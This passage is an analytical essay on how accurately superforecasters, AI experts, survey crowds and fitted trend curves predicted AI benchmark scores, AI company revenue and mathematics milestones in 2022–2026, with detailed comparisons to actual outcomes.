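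Some teams doubted that spending would grow much, arguing that the cost of training a model had been stable at around $10 million, that large companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of data would lead to smaller models. Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, although Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. They expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch assumed 34% to 91%. The experts got the level about right, at $60 million, but expected growth of only 6% to 20% a year.

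The superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve more slowly, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year compared with Epoch's 1.6 to 4.5. Errors in the spending and algorithm forecasts compound. At the fast end of both superforecaster ranges, spending and algorithms together multiply effective training resources by about 1.8 a year, while even the slow end of Epoch's ranges gives about 2.2. Epoch's figures are also estimates, but the gap is wide enough to move a timelines model's median date decades later, as Hadshar found by putting superforecasters' forecasts of such inputs into an existing model.

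### Why skill on geopolitics didn't carry over

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Most of the dramatic changes people discuss in those fields don't happen within a year, so forecasters do better if they start from the status quo and doubt exciting news. The same habit probably hurt them on AI benchmarks, where the record can only rise and a single paper can add 43 points. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that superforecasting ability in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

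Lack of technical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since Hypermind's forecasters expected more progress on MATH in 2021 than Steinhardt did. They might have done better by choosing better past cases for their usual method of starting from such cases. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* pointed out that scores on an older language benchmark, Lambada, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. A forecaster who considered cases like that could have given a jump on MATH a reasonable probability without knowing how anyone would achieve it.

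Talking to each other may have made the forecasts worse. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. The final medians were 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts, and nobody knows yet which is closer. If forecasters converge because they defer to one another, pooling their answers removes less error, and the superforecasters had erred in the same direction on the AI benchmarks.

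### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers also wanted to know whether the most accurate short-run forecasters held different views about catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. The groups differed most on the risk from AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, and none was statistically significant.

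This result can't settle who is right about the risk, partly because the two sides had made similar predictions about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that people with strong concerns about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. Accuracy over all 38 questions also reflects knowledge of hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which may have little to do with judging AI. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

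The long-run forecasts were also unstable. In a survey after the tournament, AI experts gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. They gave only a 5% chance that this would happen by 2100, which is inconsistent, because anything that happens before 2070 also happens by 2100.

The AI experts were also few and unusual, and only nine gave a date for advanced AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates across all fields of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Another quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. The AI experts' forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

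The groups do disagree on one question due in 2030, which asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If it happens, both groups will again have been surprised. If it doesn't, 1% and 9% are too close for one question to show which group judged better.

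## The 2025 benchmark survey: when the crowd matched or beat the curves

The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. At the end of 2024, a crowd with much bolder expectations answered similar questions in a new survey. Its median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, off by 7 and 13 percentage points on two others, and 20 points too low on a fifth. A curve fitted at about the same time did slightly better on the only two benchmarks where a fair comparison is possible. The crowd did much worse on AI companies' revenue, forecasting little more than half the actual figure.

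### Who answered, and what they saw

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey. AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, ran it with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, whom the organisers reached through X, a mailing list and their own networks.

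A few participants had strong forecasting records, but none were chosen for their accuracy. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the results in early 2026, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters thought the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was above 10%. These views are common among people who work on AI safety and much less common elsewhere.

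Each benchmark question came with a description of the test, human scores where available, and the best AI score so far. Respondents gave a median and, if they wanted, an 80% interval. The group forecast is the median of their medians, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Five questions asked for the best score by 31 December 2025 on benchmarks related to AI research and development:

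- RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is that of an expert's solution;
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 software problems taken from the code-sharing site GitHub;
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions;
- OSWorld, about 360 everyday tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document;
- FrontierMath, several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

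| Benchmark | Starting value shown | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

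Two of the starting values changed because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 about three weeks into the survey.

In log-odds, the overshoot on SWE-bench Verified (0.55) is about as large as the undershoot on OSWorld (0.57), and the Cybench miss is nearly twice as large (1.03). Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models that nobody tested might have beaten it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after then aren't strictly comparable.

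Overall, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. But all 684 intervals concern the same five numbers, so this is weak evidence. The figures also cover only the roughly one-third of respondents who chose to give an interval, and they don't show how wide the intervals were.

The crowd easily beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks. The survey page also had enough data to extrapolate a simple trend for OSWorld, where the best score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of the year. Extending that trend for another year gives about 43% if it is linear in percentage points, or 54% if it is linear in log-odds. The crowd's forecast of 60% was closer to the outcome than either, though a trend based on two points is a weak baseline.

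### A curve from the same winter

A better comparison for the crowd's forecasts appeared a few weeks after the survey closed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecast scores for January 2026 on three of the same benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench.

Their method has two steps. The first predicts the best model's Elo rating from its release date. Elo is a rating system that comes from chess, and here the ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The second step predicts the benchmark score from the Elo rating:

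$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here $x$ is the release date, $z$ is the Elo rating and $y$ is the benchmark score, and $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ are fitted to past data. For example, suppose the best model's rating rises by 100 points a year and each 100-point gain multiplies the odds of success by four. A score of 50% this year (odds of 1 to 1) will then rise to 80% next year (4 to 1).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$, so the forecast is still a straight line in log-odds over time. Using two equations allows the forecast to draw on more data. Only the few best models at each date can be used to estimate how fast the frontier is moving, but every model with a rating and a benchmark score can be used to fit the second equation.

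Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 older models and six other benchmarks, fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The two-step method with Elo had a root mean squared error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A version that replaced Elo with a summary of many benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2, but those scores weren't available for all the leading models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

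They made two forecasts for most benchmarks, one for low elicitation and one for high. Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model to perform well. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models with the same simple scaffold, a program that gives a model tools and instructions. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. A better scaffold can raise a model's score by a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

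| Benchmark | Outcome | Survey median (error) | High-elicitation curve (error) | Low-elicitation curve (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% (+7) | 87% (+6) | 54% (−27) |
| Cybench | 82% | 62% (−20) | 66% (−16) | 55% (−27) |
| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 1.1 (−0.03) | none | 0.73 (−0.40) |

The high-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are a fair match for the survey questions, because both concern the best publicly reported score and the target dates are almost the same. The result was close to a tie. The curve was closer on both benchmarks, but by only 1 percentage point on SWE-bench Verified and 4 on Cybench, which is less than two of Cybench's 40 tasks. The curve also had slightly newer data. Many respondents saw 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, while Pimpale and colleagues knew of the 62.2% result.

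The low-elicitation forecasts predict the score of a general-purpose model with a simple scaffold, so the best reported results can't show whether they were wrong. The same problem weakens the evidence that the crowd beat the curve on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues used scores from METR, which had not spent much effort on elicitation, and warned that their forecast might be too low as a result. The survey, by contrast, showed respondents a score that Claude had reached by making 128 attempts at each task and keeping the best. Even allowing for this difference, the curve looks slow. Its central estimate for reaching the expert's score of 1 was December 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro passed that score, on five of the tasks, about a year earlier. The 95% interval did include late 2025, but it was very wide, running from August 2025 to May 2033.

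Pimpale and colleagues expected their curves to underestimate progress in general, because they had fitted them mostly to models that predated o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The curves did underestimate progress on Cybench, but they overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. The crowd's forecasts missed in the same direction as the curves on each benchmark, so averaging the two would have improved accuracy very little.

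### FrontierMath before and after o3

Epoch AI had published FrontierMath less than two months before OpenAI announced o3, so there was no trend to extend. The best score until then was 2%. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25%, and the survey's organisers, who were unsure how to allow for the cost of running it, changed the starting value to 24%.

Of the 413 forecasters on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before o3 was announced and 275 answered afterwards. Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median forecast was around 30 points below the outcome and the later group's was around 10 points above it, which implies medians of roughly 11% and 51%. By the end of 2024, o3 had already passed the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

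The overall median of 40% therefore came from mixing forecasts that were much too low with a larger group of forecasts that were somewhat too high. The small error of 0.7 points was partly luck, because the crowd's forecast would probably have been about 50% if OpenAI had announced o3 before the survey opened, and about 10% if it had waited until February.

The announcement improved forecasts, reducing the typical error from about 30 points to about 10. But the no-change rule's error fell by a similar amount, from 39 points to 17, just because the latest score was higher. Most of the benefit came from knowing the current state of the field, as with the nowcast in inflation surveys.

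The later group's overshoot looks like an overreaction to exciting news, which the Epoch author who wrote the review calls slight, but the group may instead have started from a number that was too high. OpenAI had measured o3's score itself, while the final result came from Epoch's own tests, which often give lower numbers. Epoch's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. In log-odds, the later group expected a rise of about 1.2 from its starting value of 24%. The same rise from 18.7% leads to about 43%, which is close to the outcome, so these respondents may have judged the pace of progress quite well. The medians are approximate, and different people answered before and after the announcement, so the survey can't show how much any individual's forecast changed.

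In May 2025 the Epoch author expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. The 75% forecast was 34 points too high, compared with about 10 for the respondents who answered after o3. It was based partly on the benchmark's design. About 25% of the problems were at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level, so a system that could do most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. The author also relied on simulations of benchmark progress, which used the little data that existed.

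In hindsight, the author blames giving too much weight to o3 and assuming that the difficulty levels matched what AI systems find hard. Models can sometimes guess the answer to a difficult problem from an informal argument, without the proof a mathematician would want. The simulations had a more basic weakness because the record contained only one jump, from 2% to 24%. Almost any growth rate fits a single jump, so the result depends on what the modeller assumes.

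Better evidence came in October 2025, when Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark, to find out which problems it could solve at least occasionally. By then, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. A score of 75% within ten weeks would have required new models to reliably solve many problems that no earlier model had ever solved. Results on individual problems are a useful check on an extrapolated curve because the overall score doesn't show them.

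*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes a later audit that led Epoch to correct a large part of the benchmark. The 40.7% outcome therefore includes some faulty problems, and a forecast that came within one point of it is only weak evidence of accuracy.

### Wrong starting values on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

The crowd did worst on Cybench. The Epoch author identifies two likely causes from a few dozen respondents' explanations of their forecasts. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extrapolate the existing trend at all. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking competitions invites scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it was tested on.

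Ignoring the trend can explain only a small part of the miss, because the high-elicitation curve followed the trend and still reached only 66%. The starting value probably mattered more. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, but later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1, as Binksmith and colleagues acknowledge. The crowd expected a rise of 1.1 in log-odds from 35%. The same rise from 45% gives 71%, which would have reduced the 20-point miss by about 9 points.

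Many respondents started from too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. They saw o3's reported score of 71.7%, which the organisers later decided not to count because, by their account, it was the best of five attempts at each problem. The question allowed only one attempt, and the best single-attempt score at the end of 2024 was 62%. The forecast rise from 71.7% to 88% is about 1.1 in log-odds, and the same rise from 62% gives 82 or 83%, close to the outcome of 80.9%. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake. It started from 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

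This can't be the full explanation, because other respondents started from 55%, which was too low. Some argued that companies were working hard to raise their scores on this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly from about 70% until they level off near 90%. These arguments were sensible, and the Epoch author is puzzled that they failed. But the many different models Epoch had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the crowd was in effect predicting that a single system would do slightly better than all of them combined.

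### Revenue: $16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual

Respondents also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, which for a growing company is well above its revenue over the past year. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, an error of 0.9 doublings. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, the worst coverage in the survey.

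Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue for 2025. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third on the leaderboard, made this mistake, but it didn't affect her forecast of about $17 billion because she had multiplied the starting figure on the page, which was already annualized. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly used annualized revenue and only two clearly used the full-year total.

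The starting figure of $4.7 billion was a more serious problem, because it relied on a report of OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic). Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8, which hardly anyone expected. Even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is 0.7 doublings too low.

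Extrapolating the revenue figures on the question page would have produced a better forecast than the crowd's. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. At the same growth rates, they would have reached about $18 billion and $6 billion by December 2025. With xAI's small contribution, the total would have been about $25 billion, which is 0.3 doublings too low, a third of the crowd's error.

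The same calculation gives $5.4 billion for OpenAI in December 2024, almost exactly the corrected figure. Respondents could therefore have noticed that the starting value was out of date and estimated roughly how far off it was, but most seem to have treated an August number as a December one and left out four months of very fast growth. The trend is fragile, though, because it rests on two points per company. Extrapolating from OpenAI's figures for June and August 2024 alone ($3.4 billion and $3.6 billion) would have given much slower growth.

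Respondents had some reason to be cautious. The page mentioned OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which may have made $16 billion for the three companies look generous. Companies that already earn billions also rarely multiply their revenue by as much as 4.8. Knowledge like this from outside the series would improve many business forecasts, but it probably made this one worse.

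### Risk levels and public concern

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the organisers resolved that question as yes too. The average Brier score for these three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge skill.

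On weapons, many respondents argued that models wouldn't help experts invent truly new threats. The Epoch author thinks they were right about that but underestimated how soon a model would reach the high risk level another way, by giving enough help to people with only basic training. These questions became hard to settle after OpenAI replaced its system of risk levels in April 2025. The organisers dropped the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI had removed that category. In May they had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved as well.

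The last question concerned a Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In 2024, about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The survey's respondents expected this share to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it was 0.625%. The no-change rule was off by about 0.2 points and the crowd by 1.4. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and fears about AI safety to dominate public attention. This is understandable, since the respondents as a group worried about AI much more than most people did.

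### How far the survey supports asking people

The crowd did best on the benchmarks with the least data to extrapolate from. FrontierMath had no usable trend, OSWorld had two points over eight months, and METR's RE-Bench scores covered eight models. Extrapolation did better where there was a longer series, slightly on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and by a wide margin on revenue. This fits the idea that people help when they know something that isn't yet in the data, but the evidence comes from five related benchmarks in a single year.

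It is also doubtful that the comparison was between judgement and extrapolation, since respondents with middling forecasts for RE-Bench tended to rely on past rates of improvement, as did many who forecast revenue. They chose different periods and so reached different numbers, and the median evened out some of those differences. The survey may therefore have worked partly by combining many rough extrapolations. Judgement without a curve had its own problems. A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest that METR thought possible, while Pimpale and colleagues had built a ceiling into their forecasts.

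The choice of respondents probably helped too. People who expect fast progress will look accurate in a fast year, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had been much more sceptical. Staff of the AI Futures Project did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected, and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much. That pattern suggests general optimism about AI at least as much as insight into particular benchmarks. Smaller crowds on Metaculus answered two of the same questions. Sixteen forecasters estimated 0.93 for RE-Bench (*What will be the best normalized score achieved*, 2024), well below the survey's 1.1, and 22 estimated 42.4% for FrontierMath (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*). Neither estimate has a date, so it is unclear how much of 2025 those forecasters had already seen.

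The respondents were about right on benchmarks, but the survey gives little support for inferring that their median date for human-level machine intelligence, 2030, is also right. The AI Futures Project calls that inference a naive reading of the results. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.39$). One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Someone who thinks that high scores on tidy, automatically graded tasks reveal little about real research can forecast rapid progress on all five benchmarks and still expect human-level machines to take decades.

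## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026: forecasts overtaken by results

The people who answered the 2025 benchmark survey had volunteered, and most of them already expected fast progress. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of experts whom governments would be likely to consult. These experts expected slower progress, and results soon overtook their forecasts. On two benchmarks, AI systems have reportedly reached the scores that the median expert expected at the end of 2030. On one of these, a curve fitted to past scores could have come much closer, but only with a lucky choice of which scores to include.

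### The panel and its questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys its members about once a month, with five or six questions each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. For comparison, the same questions go to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had taken part in demanding studies before. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and there are prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

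Fewer than one in ten of the experts on the institute's lists completed a survey. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a top AI company, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. But reweighting works only if the company employees who answered think like those who declined, and they may not if the best-informed people are the least free to take part.

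The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts in the early surveys and expected slightly less progress where they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters have since been more bullish than the experts about METR's time horizon. They have also been more bullish about AI forecasting systems, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's summary of that result.

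Each question came with a description of the measure, its latest known value, if any, and rules for deciding the outcome. For FrontierMath, panelists saw the best score in Epoch AI's own tests, which was 19% as of April 2025, and a weaker model's results at each level of difficulty. For most numerical questions, they gave their median, 25th percentile and 75th percentile forecasts.

Giving forecasters a starting value helps only if the value is right. When LEAP asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist, it gave a starting value of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put the share at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Benjamin Todd (2026), a member of the panel, later compared many of LEAP's forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that most forecasters expected 4% by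 the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. They expected the share to double, and it grew by only about 40% from the corrected value, but their forecasts were still too low because the starting value was too low.

### FrontierMath: a small miss, then a large one

The table shows the median forecasts for the best FrontierMath score. The range is the median expert's 25th to 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues say only that superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts'.

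| Date | Experts | Experts' range | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 1 January 2028 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 1 January 2031 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 50% | not yet due |

The experts' first forecast was respectable. It was 10 percentage points too low, but the outcome was just inside their range, and the no-change rule was off by 22 points. The forecasts for later years look much worse. According to Todd, by September 2026 the best score was already above a level that the median expert thought had a 25% chance of being exceeded by the end of 2030.

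The experts expected progress to slow down sharply, even when measured in log-odds. Their medians imply a gain of about 0.9 a year until the end of 2025, 0.5 a year until the end of 2027 and 0.3 a year after that. The actual score rose at a rate of about 1.5 a year from April to December 2025, and then rose by 3.1 in under nine months.

Panelists with low forecasts often thought that the fastest progress was over and the S-curve was about to flatten. But a score of 19% is well below the middle of an S-curve that ends near 100%, so flattening at that point would have needed some other cause. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, and another respondent didn't think AI companies were focused on it. Panelists with high forecasts more often looked at progress on earlier benchmarks. One noted that the best score on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021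 to 72% in 2023, and concluded that 70% to 80% or more on FrontierMath was plausible by 2028. The reasoning was good, but progress was faster than this panelist expected.

### Would a curve have done better?

The simplest test is to extend a straight line, in log-odds, through the best scores at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Log-odds rose by 0.78 in that year, from 24% (OpenAI's figure for o3) to 40.7%. Nine more months at that rate give about 55% for September 2026. If the line starts from 18.7%, Epoch's score for o3, the yearly rise is 1.09 and the forecast is about 61%. Both forecasts are far below 94%, which the first line would have reached around the start of 2030.

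The curve has an unfair advantage over the panel in this test, because it uses a result from December 2025, months after the panelists answered. A modeller with only the information they had would have had to use the best score from June 2024, which Murphy and colleagues give as 1.03%, and the 19% from April 2025. The table compares several such forecasts. LEAP didn't ask about September 2026, so the experts' figure for that month lies on a line between their medians for the dates before and after it.

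| Forecast | Latest score used | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | April 2025 | 31% | 39% |
| No change | April 2025 | 19% | 19% |
| Straight line in percentages, from June 2024 | April 2025 | 34% | 50% |
| Log-odds line, from June 2024 | April 2025 | 77% | 98% |
| Log-odds line, from June 2024 | August 2025 | 57% | 93% |
| Log-odds line, from o3 at 24% | December 2025 | (used) | 55% |
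| Log-odds line, from o3 at 18.7% | December 2025 | (used) | 61% |
| Result | | 40.7% | 94% |

The log-odds line, fitted to the same data the panel had, was 36 percentage points too high for the end of 2025 but only 4 points too high nine months later. A forecaster who saw the large error in its first eight months would have had little reason to keep using it. The line's slope also depends on very little evidence. The early model's score of 1.03% is three correct answers out of about 290 problems. If the model had solved six, the forecast for the end of 2025 would have been 64% instead of 77%.

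The line with an August 2025 score of 29% gave the closest forecast for September 2026, but that also looks like luck. The best score was still 29% in November, when Murphy and colleagues published their paper, so refitting the line that month would have made it flatter. The experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was closest to the straight line in raw percentages, so many of them may just have been adding percentage points.

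### The benchmark changed in June 2026

The jump to 94% is also partly due to a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% and assumed 10% to be safe. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a system that solves it correctly gets no credit, so fixing the answer can raise scores without any progress in AI.

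At the extreme, if all the problems with errors had been impossible to get right, 40.7% of the whole set would have been about 70% of the sound problems, and o3's 18.7% would have been about 32%. A log-odds line through those two adjusted scores gives 89% for September 2026, close to the reported result. The real effect was probably much smaller, because models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, which under this assumption would be nearly every sound problem. Still, the 2025 and 2026 scores aren't strictly comparable, and both the experts and the curves may have been less wrong than the raw scores suggest.

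The panel's forecasts for 2028 and 2031 may have a different official outcome. Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch changes the existing problems, the institute will try to have leading models tested on the April 2025 version. If wrong answers remain in that version, even a perfect mathematician would score well below 100%.

### LiveCodeBench Pro: five problems out of 15

In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025. On either figure, AI reached the level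 forecast for the end of 2030 within a few weeks of the survey.

The benchmark is less reliable than these percentages suggest. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems. When the survey ran, the top four models had each solved one of them, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and there are many chances for such a lucky result because the question counts the best score by any model and the benchmark's problems change over time. The outcome will also stay at or above 33% even if models score lower on future problems.

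With only one correct answer per model, there was no trend to extrapolate, but the results for individual problems gave a hint. The top models had not all solved the same problem, and together they had solved three, or 20%. The median expert was therefore forecasting that no single model would match that combined total within a year.

### Revenue

Todd reports that the panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion in July. So far the forecast is only 0.15 doublings too low, but the gap will grow if revenue keeps rising.

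The leading companies' revenue rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion in 2025. Growth at the same rate in 2026 would bring it to about $75 billion by the end of July and $145 billion by the end of the year. The trend extrapolation was therefore also too low in July, but it would pass $90 billion long before December. If the superforecasters answered around the turn of the year, they expected revenue to triple, as many respondents to the previous year's survey had. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

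Todd's own median forecast for the end of 2026 is $225 billion, and he thinks it may be too high. Revenue would have to grow more than sevenfold in a year to reach that figure.

### Todd's account of his own errors

Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. By October 2026 he thought he had been too cautious. Of his five LEAP forecasts that he could assess, three outcomes were inside his intervals and two were far above them. On FrontierMath he had forecast 32%, almost the same as the median expert. (He gives the date as the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 1 January 2026, so he probably means the end of 2025.)

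Todd gives two main reasons for his early errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued. He also judged benchmark scores in raw percentages instead of log-odds. Raw percentages make progress on a hard benchmark look slow just before it becomes obvious. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

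His scorecard is useful because he names his mistakes, but he chose which forecasts to include, and several of them depend on the same few models. He is also lenient towards the leaders of AI companies. He calls them only a little too optimistic, yet suggests that what they predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months. The upper end is three times as long as they predicted. The median expert erred by a similar factor in the other direction on FrontierMath, expecting a score to take about five and a half years when it took well under two.

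However, Todd says AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had predicted.

### Unsolved mathematics

If recent claims hold up, forecasters missed by more on research mathematics than on any benchmark. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, asked more than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences about future milestones. It published the results in September 2026. Todd reports that the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

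LEAP's experts answered a similar question in the second half of 2025. They gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Interpolating linearly between the last two figures puts the 50% point in mid-2038, about 16 years earlier than in the AI Impacts survey. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because LEAP counted substantial help and asked a broader group of experts. LEAP's panelists had also seen AI systems reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and several mentioned it.

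In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October it was also claiming solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Todd thinks the Navier–Stokes solution is probably real, but mathematicians have not formally validated it, and he expects validation could take several years. He had forecast only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had assumed that a system might do well on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, and still lack the new ideas needed to solve an open problem.

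The experts' 10% forecast could still score well even if the proof is correct. LEAP will count a solution only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports one and a panel of five mathematicians agrees that AI made an important contribution. If that takes until 2028, the first question resolves as no.

### When the wording changes the forecast

LEAP's first survey also described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator in most kinds of work. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people. The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

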